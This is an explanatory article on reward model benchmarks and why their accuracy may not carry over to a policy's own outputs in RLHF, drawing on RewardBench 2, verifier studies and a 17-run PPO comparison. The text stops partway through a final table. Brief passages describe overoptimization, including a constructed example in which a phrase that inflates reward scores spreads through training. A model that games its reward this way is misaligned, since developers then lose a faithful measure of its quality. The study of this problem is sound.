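# Reward model benchmarks and the outputs that reward models score in training

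## What benchmarks measure and what training requires

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a response to a prompt a numerical score representing the response's quality. Developers of language models use reward models mostly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the language model towards responses with higher scores. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several responses to the same prompt, without training the language model further. In both cases the reward model takes the place of people, who could never grade that many responses.

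A poor reward model can spoil a training run, so researchers compare reward models on benchmarks before they use them. A static benchmark scores every reward model on the same fixed set of prompts and labelled responses. This is quick: *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports about eight minutes for an average reward model of 8 billion parameters. Researchers can also judge a reward model by training a language model with it and evaluating the result, but this takes far longer. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) adds that a poor result doesn't show whether the reward model or the training algorithm was at fault.

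The responses in a benchmark come from a mixture of models, most of them older or weaker than the model that a developer is now training. In use, a reward model scores the outputs of one particular language model, the policy, and in reinforcement learning the policy changes because of those scores. Accuracy on the benchmark's fixed responses may therefore not always carry over to the policy's own outputs. *R-Align* (2026) compares two generative reward models (language models that write out a judgement instead of returning only a number), Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which reach similar accuracy on three benchmarks. When each supervised an RLHF run, the reward climbed steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Two reward models are a small sample, and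 the comparison does not establish which feature of the benchmarks hid the difference. Still, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) observes that most benchmarks evaluate reward models in isolation from any policy, so such a difference can easily go unnoticed.

### Reward models, best-of-n and PPO

To build a reward model, developers usually take a copy of a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it on preference data. Each item of that data is a prompt with two responses and a label for the better one, the label coming from a person or from another model. The standard way to turn such labels into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on ranking things by paired comparison. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that $y_1$ is the better response is then

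$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

and training adjusts the reward model so that the labels in the data become as probable as possible. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Only the difference between the two scores enters. One could add 100 to every score for a given prompt and the formula would not notice, so a score of 7 has no meaning by itself.

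Best-of-n is the simplest use of a reward model. The policy produces n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. This changes the distribution of responses users see without changing the policy's weights.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the weights. It works in rounds. The policy samples responses to a batch of training prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes responses that scored better than expected more probable and the others less so, with a limit on how far one update can go. The next round's responses come from the updated policy. Responses sampled from the policy as it is at that moment of training are on-policy outputs. In the form that Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give, the quantity to maximize is

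$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)] - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting policy. The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure, in nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm), of how far the output distribution has moved from where it began. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the policy closer to home.

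A reward model's score is a proxy for the true quality of a response, which no one can write down as a function. In experiments, researchers therefore treat another score as the truth and call it the gold reward. This score often comes from a larger reward model instead of people. If training or selection continues past some point, the original reward model's score can keep rising while the gold reward falls, which is called overoptimization.

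### One reward model, many accuracies

Benchmarks mostly report accuracy. Pairwise accuracy is the share of response pairs in which the reward model scores the better response higher. That sounds like a property of the reward model, but the definition that Razin and colleagues use has another ingredient:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{x,\mathcal{D}}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\{y,y'\} \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{sign}(r(x,y) - r(x,y')) = \mathrm{sign}(r_G(x,y) - r_G(x,y'))\big]\Big]$$

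Here $r_G$ is the true reward, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the reward model and the true reward put the pair in the same order and 0 otherwise. The pairs come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The same reward model can have a different accuracy if $\mathcal{D}$ changes or, because accuracy is averaged over prompts, if the set of prompts changes.

A reward model's accuracy can vary widely within one section of a benchmark. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the original RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark of this kind. In one subset, each pair has a chat response that earlier judges had rated 7 to 8 out of ten and another rated 5 to 6, and the reward model Starling-RM-34B orders 91.9% of the pairs correctly. In another subset of the same section, the wrong response is a competent answer to a slightly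 different question, and Starling-RM-34B orders 31.3% of the pairs correctly, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

One of the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained scores 85.9% on RewardBench but 62.9% on a set of human votes from another benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). Some of that drop comes from disagreement among people, not from the responses. Because of such disagreement, Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling for scores on older human-labelled test sets at 60 to 70%.

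Developers use benchmarks to choose between reward models, so a change in the level of scores need not matter much if the ranking stays the same. Across 17 reward models, Malik and colleagues found correlations between 0.89 and 0.98 for every pairing of five evaluations. However, three of the 17 are deliberately bad models, trained on preference data with flipped labels, and including them widens the range of scores and raises the correlations. The correlations are also only between static benchmarks, and a policy's own outputs have yet another distribution.

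### Whose responses the benchmarks hold

The original RewardBench has nearly 3,000 prompts in its four main sections, each with a correct or better response ("chosen") and a worse one ("rejected"). Much of its Chat section pairs responses from a strong model with responses from a weak one. A hundred pairs compare GPT-4 Turbo with Alpaca 7B, an early instruction-following model. The responses come from AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo had a win rate of 97.7% against a reference model and Alpaca 7B had a win rate of 26.5%. Another 95 pairs compare Llama 2 Chat 70B (92.7%) with Guanaco 13B (52.6%), which were picked because their responses have almost the same average length, and 95 more compare Tülu 2 70B with OpenAI's Davinci-003. These models all date from 2022 and 2023.

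The other sections of RewardBench depend less on gaps between models. Most pairs in Chat Hard are trick cases, such as a rejected response that answers a similar but different question. In two of the Safety subsets, GPT-3.5 wrote the refusals and an uncensored version of Mistral 7B wrote the harmful answers. The Reasoning section pairs working code with buggy code, often differing by one or two tokens, and human reference solutions in mathematics with faulty ones from a fine-tuned GPT-4. A reward model could score well on the mathematics pairs by telling human text from machine text, and Lambert and colleagues warn of spurious correlations in the format of the reasoning data. A fifth section, which has half weight in the overall score, uses test sets from older preference datasets.

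RewardBench 2 is a newer and harder benchmark from largely the same group. It has 1,865 prompts, and outside its Ties domain each comes with four responses of which one is correct. The reward model gets credit only if it scores that one above the other three. Guessing yields 25%, so 60% on RewardBench 2 is a better result than 60% on a benchmark of pairs. Twenty models supplied responses, alongside some that people wrote:

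| Domain | Prompts | Models in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B Instruct; Qwen2.5 7B and 72B Instruct; Tulu 3 8B and 70B; Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3; Claude 3.5 Sonnet; GPT-4o |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct; Tulu 3 70B; Qwen2.5 72B Instruct; Claude 3.5 Sonnet; GPT-4o |
| Math | 183 | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B Instruct; Qwen2.5 72B Instruct; Qwen2.5-Math 7B and 72B Instruct; DeepSeekMath 7B RL; Claude 3.5 Sonnet; GPT-4o |
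| Safety | 450 | Llama 2 7B Chat; Llama 3.1 8B and 70B Instruct; Llama 3.2 1B Instruct; Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3; OLMoE 1B-7B; Qwen2 0.5B and Qwen2.5 14B Instruct; Dolphin 2.0 Mistral 7B; Tulu 2 DPO 70B; Zephyr 7B; GPT-4o |
| Focus | 495 | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B Instruct; Tulu 3 8B and 70B; Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3; Qwen2.5 7B and 72B Instruct; GPT-4o |
| Ties | 102 | No pool: the researchers made the items by hand, with help from AI models |

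The newest models, Tulu 3 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from late 2024. The Safety pool includes a model with only half a billion parameters because recent models refuse so reliably that Malik and colleagues could not get enough bad responses from them.

Many of the wrong responses are also wrong on purpose. In Factuality, somewhat more than half of the items use responses from models that were told to include subtle errors. In Focus, a language model first altered the prompt slightly so that the response would not answer the original question. Malik and colleagues found that Factuality items were hardest for reward models when all the wrong responses were natural mistakes, which are the kind a policy makes in training.

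### Four ways in which benchmark and training can differ

Benchmark responses and the outputs that a reward model scores in training can differ in which model wrote them, how far apart in quality the compared responses are, whether selection or optimization has pushed them towards high reward, and which prompts they answer. These differences are better described separately than grouped under the term "off-policy", because each can change without the others and a remedy for one may do nothing for the rest.

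A benchmark mixes responses from many models, whereas in training a single model writes them all. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank eight models' responses to 977 prompts. They found that reward models rank responses from their own base model, or from models in the same lineage (those descended from one base model through successive stages of training), slightly higher than other reward models do. This bias distorts a comparison between a Tulu response and a Qwen response, but it cancels out between two Tulu responses if both get the same bonus. In this respect, a mixed benchmark could make a reward model look worse than it would be in training.

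Some evidence that it matters which model writes the responses comes from the data used to train reward models, rather than the data used to test them. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares reward models trained on pairs of responses from the policy itself, Qwen3-8B-Base, with reward models trained on pairs from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1 labelled both sets. After reinforcement learning, the policy's win rate was 26.8% with the reward model trained on its own responses and 22.4% with the one trained on Gemini's. Its score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, was also higher with the reward model trained on its own responses (0.304 against 0.280). However, Gemini's responses also differ from the policy's in quality, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of authorship from that of quality.

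Benchmarks can pair responses that differ much more in quality than the ones a reward model compares in training. A GPT-4 Turbo response is easy to rank against one from Alpaca 7B, but two samples from the same policy are often nearly equal, and a reward model that ranks the first pair correctly may do little better than chance on the second. Researchers widen this gap when they clean a benchmark by discarding pairs on which judges disagree, which removed around 30% of the Factuality items in RewardBench 2. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but the discarded items are likely to include many of the pairs that were closest in quality.

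Malik and colleagues found the same narrowing when they prepared their best-of-n experiments. They tried generating responses with three stronger models, but too many of the 16 samples per prompt were correct, which left the reward models little to choose between. They therefore used a weaker model, Tulu 3 8B SFT. That was a reasonable way to tell reward models apart, but a developer training a strong policy can't replace it with a weaker one. Still, a single policy can produce widely different responses to one prompt, such as a mathematics problem that it solves about half the time.

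Training uses responses that have been selected or optimized for high reward, while RewardBench's responses were chosen without regard to how the reward model under test would score them. Best-of-n returns whichever response the reward model scores highest. That score combines the response's true quality with the reward model's error, so the winner of 16 samples is more likely than a typical response to have an error in its favour. PPO strengthens this effect because each update makes such responses more frequent in the next round. A benchmark built by sampling from the policy before training would have responses from the model being trained, with roughly the right gaps in quality, but they still wouldn't have been selected or optimized for high reward.

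In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores responses only to the prompts in the training set, as Razin and colleagues stress. In best-of-n, it scores responses to whatever prompts users send. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are unreleased questions that people had put to chatbots, and Malik and colleagues checked them against twenty common evaluations to rule out overlap. This guards against contamination, but it also makes the prompts a general sample, which may not resemble a given developer's training set.

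A policy-matched test set is a labelled test set whose responses come from the policy that the reward model will train or select from. The differences in quality between its responses are therefore usually limited to those the policy produces. Whether the test set also reflects the effects of optimization and the right prompts depends on when the developer samples the responses and which prompts they use.

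### A constructed example

The effect of the quality gap alone is easy to calculate under simple assumptions. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose the reward model's score is the response's true quality plus an independent random error. True quality is normally distributed across responses with standard deviation $s$, and the error is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $e$. (Wen and colleagues also assume normal rewards and normal noise when they relate accuracy to overoptimization.) For two responses, let $D$ be the difference in their true quality and $N$ the difference in their errors. Their scores differ by $D + N$, so the reward model orders the pair correctly when $D + N$ has the same sign as $D$.

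Now divide $D$ by its own standard deviation, $\sqrt{2}\,s$, and $N$ by its own, $\sqrt{2}\,e$, and plot the two results as a point in the plane. Since both are now standard normal and independent, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The reward model is wrong when the error outweighs the difference in quality and has the opposite sign. The directions in which that happens form two opposite wedges, each with an angle of $\pi/2 - \arctan(s/e)$. Together they take up a share of $1/2 - (1/\pi)\arctan(s/e)$ of the full circle, and what remains is the pairwise accuracy:

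$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{s}{e}$$

So accuracy depends on the ratio of the two spreads. Let $e = 1$. Benchmark pairs with a wide spread of quality, $s = 3$, give an accuracy of about 90%. A policy's near-equal samples, with $s = 0.3$, give about 59%. The reward model is the same in both cases, and so is the size of its errors. A second reward model with half the noise can be put beside it:

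| Spread of true quality, $s$ | Accuracy with noise $e = 1$ | Accuracy with noise $e = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 95% |
| 1 | 75% | 85% |
| 0.3 | 59% | 67% |

The fall from 90% to 59% matters less than its size suggests. Wrong choices become about four times as common, but the two responses in a wrongly ordered pair differ less in true quality, by about 0.30 points on average with $s = 0.3$, against about 0.85 points with $s = 3$. Averaged over all pairs, the loss in quality rises only from about 0.09 to about 0.12 points. Independent errors also tend to average out over the many samples of a training run. The less noisy reward model still scores higher in every row. If errors really were like this, a developer who wanted only to pick the better of two reward models could use pairs with any spread of quality, and matching the responses to the policy would not change the ranking.

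The example leaves out systematic error, which depends on some feature of the response and so recurs whenever the feature does. Suppose that the reward model with $e = 1$ also adds two points to any response that ends with a particular reassuring phrase, and that no response in the benchmark contains the phrase. Its benchmark accuracy stays at 90%. But if we sample two responses from the policy, with $s = 0.3$, and only one has the phrase, the reward model will score that one higher about 91% of the time, almost regardless of which is better. This error does not average out, and reinforcement learning will make the phrase more common because it so reliably raises the score. A benchmark whose responses all come from other models may never include the phrase.

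Systematic errors can also reverse a ranking of reward models, which independent noise of constant size cannot do. A reward model with little noise and one systematic error will be more accurate than a noisier model on responses that do not trigger the error, but may be less accurate on responses that do. Malik and colleagues found that some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores produced worse policies in PPO than lower-scoring models did. Independent noise alone cannot explain these reversals, so they must also involve systematic error or a property of reward models that accuracy does not measure.

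## How accuracy changes when the responses change

Razin and colleagues warn that benchmark accuracy may mislead when the policy's outputs differ substantially from the benchmark's responses. One way to check is to keep the reward model fixed and change the responses. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) did this in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They tested one small reward model from the OpenAssistant project on pairs of English summaries, where the prompt is the text to summarize. To make the material unfamiliar, they machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German.

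LeVine and colleagues measured calibration as well as accuracy. A reward model's confidence is the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the response it scores higher, based on the scores of both responses. A well-calibrated reward model orders 80% of pairs correctly among those where its confidence is 80%. To compute the expected calibration error, they sorted the pairs into ten bands of confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, weighting each band by its number of pairs.

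| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses lowered the reward model's accuracy by 6.6 points, while translating the prompts lowered it by only 2.0. Calibration improved slightly with translated prompts but became clearly worse with translated responses, because the model's confidence didn't fall enough to match its lower accuracy. Calibration matters for training because reinforcement learning uses the size of the differences between scores as well as their order.

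A second experiment inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, at rates from low to very high. Accuracy fell faster than confidence at low rates, but at high rates confidence fell too, and calibration was better than on the original English. Translating the text gave results similar to changing about 15% of the words. Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than LeVine and colleagues had expected, which suggests that this reward model's scores depended largely on the wording of the summaries and little on the text being summarized.

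Neither change makes responses look much like those of a stronger policy. LeVine and colleagues say that the random word changes do not represent any real-world shift, and that the original preference label may no longer hold when many words are changed. Random words make a text worse and visibly odd, whereas a stronger policy writes fluent text whose mistakes lie in the content. The translation experiment is more useful because it applies the same change to both responses, so most of the difference in quality between them should survive, apart from what the translation garbles. The 6.6-point drop is therefore a rough estimate of how much unfamiliarity alone can lower accuracy, for one small reward model and one kind of unfamiliarity.

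LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar pairs from the scores alone, using the quantity $-\log(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})$, which is high when both scores are low. This method ranked a pair with translated responses as more unfamiliar than an English pair about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Developers should be careful about using it on a policy in training, because a high reward counts as a sign of familiarity, so the method is least likely to flag the responses that training has pushed towards high reward.

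### Natural errors and errors made on request

While building RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues ran tests on responses that come closer to a policy's outputs. They compared three versions of the Factuality domain: one with only natural mistakes, one with only errors elicited with a system prompt, and one with both. The version with only natural mistakes was the hardest, but they give no accuracy figures for the three versions, so the size of the effect is unknown. They kept a mixture because natural mistakes alone would have left too few items.

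A policy in training makes only natural mistakes, so a Factuality score based partly on requested errors will tend to overstate how well the reward model ranks the policy's true and false answers. The comparison does not show whether it also changes the ranking of reward models. One plausible reason for the difference in accuracy is that a model writing errors on request departs from what it would otherwise have said, which may leave traces in the text. A natural mistake involves no such departure, and a reward model built from a similar language model may have learned the same falsehood.

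Malik and colleagues also varied which models wrote the four responses in an item. In one variant a single model wrote all four, and in the other the responses came from the whole pool at random. Neither variant was clearly harder, and reward models' scores on the variants had correlations above 0.85. If reward models' bias towards their own lineage had a large effect on Factuality, their scores on the two variants should have differed more, because the bias cancels out when one model writes all four responses.

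That is evidence against one reason for matching the benchmark to the policy, but it is not conclusive. A correlation of 0.85 still leaves about 28% of the variation in one set of scores unexplained by the other, so reward models with similar scores can rank in a different order on the two sets. More importantly, the single-author variant still includes responses from many models. One model writes all the responses to a given prompt, but another may write those to the next. If a reward model handles one policy's outputs badly, the average over authors will hide it, whereas a test set drawn entirely from that policy would show it.

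### Errors by stronger models

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, break their results down by which model wrote the response. They used 15 language models both as generators, which answer problems, and as verifiers, which check the answers. There were 2,347 problems in mathematics, 1,196 in general knowledge and 901 in reasoning about text, all with known answers. Each verifier wrote out its reasoning and then gave a verdict of correct or incorrect. The verifiers were prompted language models rather than reward models trained to output a score, but both kinds of model have to judge a response without seeing the right answer.

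Verifiers were much worse at catching wrong answers from stronger generators. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. To keep the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues used only problems on which every generator had produced at least one wrong answer. The verifiers were good at accepting correct answers, and became slightly better as the generators got stronger.

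A short calculation turns these rates into the pairwise accuracy that benchmarks report. Suppose we use the verdict as a reward, 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", and compare a right answer with a wrong one, counting a tie as half a success. Then

$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of right answers accepted} + \text{share of wrong answers rejected})$$

Even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every right answer, its accuracy would be at most 84% on pairs from Llama 3.1 8B and 58.5% on pairs from Qwen3-32B. A developer who measured it on the weaker model's answers and then used it to train the stronger model would find it much less accurate than expected.

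Zhou and colleagues examined the answers to find out why. Weak generators often contradict themselves or make other errors that are easy to see, and a separate language model found fewer such errors in the answers of stronger generators. When a strong generator overlooks a case early on, the rest of its solution tends to follow consistently from the mistake. The difficulty of the problem explains less. Verifiers recognized right answers less often on harder problems, but there was no consistent trend in how often they rejected wrong ones. The pattern for stronger generators also held in further tests with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

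The generators in Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, are stronger still: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, the first of them at its high reasoning setting and the last with extended thinking. The benchmark has 200 of their solutions to recent olympiad problems. Mathematicians labelled all 1,860 steps, and a step that builds on an earlier mistake counts as wrong. Among the 29 models that Pandit and colleagues tested were process reward models, which score each step of a solution separately. One of these, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scores 78.3 at finding the first error on the older benchmark ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify. (The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on flawed solutions and one on sound ones, so a model that calls everything correct gets zero.)

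That whole drop can't be attributed to the models that wrote the solutions, because ProcessBench also has easier problems, most of which ask for a single final answer, while nearly four fifths of Hard2Verify is open-ended. The comparison within Hard2Verify is better because its three generators worked from the same pool of 80 problems. When the same three models acted as verifiers, Claude Sonnet 4's errors were the easiest to catch. It was also the weakest solver, with only 4 of its 72 solutions entirely correct. But the hardest errors to catch were Gemini 2.5 Pro's, even though GPT-5 was the strongest solver. A policy's strength is therefore only a rough guide to how well a reward model will detect the policy's mistakes.

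Weaker verifiers failed on Hard2Verify by marking almost every step as correct. This would make them nearly useless as a reward, since right and wrong solutions would get almost the same score. Checking each solution several times may not help much either. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats the chance of accepting a wrong answer as specific to each error. An error that a verifier accepts 20% of the time will rarely pass five checks, but one that it accepts 99% of the time will pass all five about 95% of the time. A verifier can catch most errors in general and still almost always accept many of the errors that a particular generator tends to make, so the paper concludes that this weakness can be measured only on that generator's own errors. Better measurement may still do little to predict training results. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When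 Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found that giving more weight to test pairs the policy was likely to produce did not consistently improve those predictions.

### Unfamiliar or harder

A reward model can lose accuracy on a new policy's responses for two reasons. The responses may be unlike anything in its training data, so it makes larger errors. Or they may be closer to each other in quality, or wrong in subtler ways, which makes them harder for any judge, including a person, to evaluate.

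A fall in accuracy doesn't by itself show whether the responses have become closer in quality or the reward model's errors have grown. In the constructed example of the previous section, accuracy depended only on $s/e$, the spread of true quality divided by the spread of the reward model's errors. A fall from 90% to 75% means that this ratio has dropped from about 3 to 1, which could happen because the differences in quality shrank to a third or because the errors tripled.

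Zhou and colleagues' results mostly suggest that the responses became harder to judge, since nearly all their verifiers got worse as the generators got stronger. However, the fifteen verifiers are language models trained on similar text, so the same responses could be unfamiliar to all of them. Hard2Verify's responses were clearly difficult for people to judge as well, although the problems were difficult too. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling them, or over two and a half hours per solution, even with the official solutions for reference.

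One control is to change the form of the responses while keeping their content. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write both responses in most pairs, then produced each response in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. When the wrong response had the more elaborate style, Skywork-Reward, one of the best reward models at the time, ordered only 46.6% of pairs correctly, worse than guessing. In an example about Schrödinger's cat, another reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence, 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence. The extra words made the answer no more accurate, so the higher score is an error rather than a close call. The same method would work on a policy's outputs. If accuracy recovered when they were rewritten in the style of an older model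 without changing their substance, then their style caused the errors.

Style isn't the only thing that can be unfamiliar, so a more general control has several judges assess the same responses from several authors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) did this for questions about medical images. Six models answered the questions, and each verifier judged wrong answers from all six without knowing who had written them. In outline, the analysis splits the log-odds that verifier $v$ accepts a wrong answer from generator $g$ into three parts:

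$$\log\frac{P(\text{accept})}{1-P(\text{accept})} = a_v + b_g + c\cdot\mathbb{1}[v=g]$$

Here $a_v$ is how lenient the verifier is in general, $b_g$ is how hard the generator's errors are for every verifier to catch, and $c$ is the verifier's extra leniency towards its own errors. In the study, $c$ was consistently positive, so a judge can also do badly because responses are too familiar. The term $b_g$ is needed to separate this self-preference from errors that are hard for every verifier. On Hard2Verify, both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were worst at catching errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's poor accuracy on its own solutions does not by itself show self-preference. For reward models, one could replace the last term with a measure of how far the responses are from each reward model's training data. Any drop in accuracy that remained specific to particular reward models would then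 suggest that the responses were unfamiliar to them.

The most direct control is to have people judge the same two sets of pairs. The following numbers are invented, and use the formula from the constructed example:

| Judge | Pairs from older models | Pairs from the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 90% | 75% |
| People, if the policy's responses are only unfamiliar to the reward model | 95% | 95% |
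| People, if the policy's responses are only harder | 95% | 85% |

In the second row, people are as accurate as before, so the differences in quality can't have shrunk and the reward model's errors must have grown. In the third row, people's accuracy falls about as much as expected if the differences in quality had shrunk to a third of their earlier size, which accounts for the reward model's whole drop. Real results would probably fall between the two. The comparison requires correct answers that don't come from the people being tested, such as known answers in mathematics or the judgements of specialists with much more time. A stronger language model is a risky substitute, because its judgement may also shift on unfamiliar responses. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) makes this point about its own gold judge, so it does not treat a difference between reward models in training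 as proof that the policy's changing outputs caused the difference.

A developer choosing between reward models should run the control on at least two of them. If the pairs are only harder, the same model may still be more accurate, as in the constructed example. But the effect of unfamiliar responses depends on what each model was trained on, so the model that is more accurate on the benchmark may be less accurate than the other on the policy's outputs.

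## Seventeen reward models used in PPO

Malik and colleagues also tested whether RewardBench 2 scores carry over to training. They ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting each run from Tulu 3 8B SFT. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) had trained this model on example responses (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) but not yet on preferences. The KL coefficient, $\lambda$ in the PPO objective, was 0.05, and the prompts came from the preference data that Ai2 used for Tulu 3 8B. Malik and colleagues scored each policy on nine tasks from Ai2's evaluation suite and reported the average for the run's best checkpoint. The starting policy averages 54.1 on these tasks. Each run took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours, so a benchmark that predicted the result in eight minutes would be very useful.

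Fourteen of the reward models start from Tulu 3 8B SFT or from a later version that Ai2 trained with reinforcement learning. The other three start from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All these models descend from Llama 3.1 8B Base, but Ai2 trained the Tulu models from that base and Meta trained the Instruct model, each with its own data. Malik and colleagues count only the Tulu-based reward models as sharing the policy's lineage, and "same-lineage" is used that way here. They left out more distant reward models, such as those built on Qwen, because these tokenize text differently from the policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, Ai2's documentation for the training code, says that the code rejects a reward model whose vocabulary differs in size from the policy's.

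Each reward model was trained on the Tulu data, the Skywork data, or both. The Tulu data has 270,000 pairs of responses that GPT-4o judged, and the Skywork data has 80,000 pairs selected from existing preference datasets. Runs 10 to 12 use the three deliberately bad reward models as controls.

| Run | Base model | Preference data | Learning rate, epochs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
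| 1 | Tulu RL | Both | 1e-6, 2 | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| 2 | Tulu SFT | Both | 3e-6, 1 | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| 3 | Tulu RL | Both | 1e-6, 1 | 64.8 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| 4 | Tulu SFT | Tulu | 3e-6, 1 | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| 5 | Tulu SFT | Tulu | 1e-6, 2 | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| 6 | Tulu SFT | Tulu | 1e-6, 3 | 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
| 7 | Tulu SFT | Tulu | 3e-6, 1 | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| 8 | Tulu SFT | Tulu | 2e-5, 1 | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
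| 9 | Tulu SFT | Tulu | 2e-5, 3 | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| 10 | Tulu SFT | Tulu, flipped | 2e-5, 1 | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| 11 | Tulu SFT | Tulu, flipped | 1e-6, 1 | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| 12 | Tulu SFT | Tulu, flipped | 3e-6, 1 | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| 13 | Llama Instruct | Both | 3e-6, 1 | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| 14 | Llama Instruct | Both | 3e-6, 1 | 71.9 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| 15 | Llama Instruct | Tulu | 3e-6, 1 | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
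| 16 | Tulu SFT | Skywork | 3e-6, 2 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| 17 | Tulu SFT | Skywork | 3e-6, 1 | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

The learning rate and number of epochs (passes through the data) are those used to train the reward model. The last column is the trained policy's average score on the nine tasks.

### Benchmark scores and trained policies

The reward models in runs 1 to 9 score from about 50% to 69% on RewardBench 2, yet all nine produced policies averaging between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model in run 9 scores almost 19 points lower than the one in run 1, but its policy scores 0.4 points higher. Ai2's Tulu 3 8B DPO, which learned directly from the preference data without a reward model, averages 60.3. Any reasonable reward model from the same lineage seems to produce a policy at about that level. Malik and colleagues note that Ivison and colleagues saw the same plateau in earlier PPO experiments.

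The three Llama-based reward models have the highest benchmark scores, from 69.4% to 72.9%, but their policies averaged only 54.5 to 56.4. Those averages are 0.4 to 2.3 points above the starting policy, compared with gains of 5.4 to 6.6 points in runs 1 to 9. Run 13 used the reward model with the highest benchmark score, but its policy finished only 0.3 points ahead of the policy from run 11, whose reward model scores slightly below chance on RewardBench 2. The policies from the two reward models trained only on Skywork data fell in between, at 57.0 and 58.5.

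The low PPO scores are harder to interpret because each run is scored at its best checkpoint. An early checkpoint is still close to the starting policy and should score around 54, so a policy that barely changed and one that got steadily worse could both end up with about that score. (Run 12's 38.0 shows that early checkpoints don't always keep the score that high.) The scores therefore don't show whether the Llama-based reward models damaged the policy or simply failed to improve it.

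Whether the benchmark appears to predict PPO depends heavily on which reward models enter the calculation. These correlations follow from the table above:

| Correlation between | All 17 | Without runs 10–12 | Runs 1–9 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| RewardBench 2 and PPO | 0.72 | −0.72 | −0.26 |
| Best-of-16 and PPO | 0.85 | −0.54 | −0.11 |

Across all 17 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores seem to predict PPO results fairly well. Without the three controls, which no developer would consider using, the correlation is the same size but negative. This negative correlation mostly reflects the Llama-based models, so it does not mean that raising a reward model's accuracy makes the policy worse. Runs 1 to 9 show little correlation in either direction. The benchmark can identify a reward model that is too bad to use, but it did not help choose the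 best usable one for PPO.

Other static benchmarks would have misled a developer in much the same way. Malik and colleagues ran the 17 reward models on the original RewardBench, RM-Bench and both parts of PPE. One part of PPE uses human votes, and the other uses answers known to be right or wrong.

| Reward models | RewardBench | RM-Bench | PPE, correctness | PPE, human votes | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
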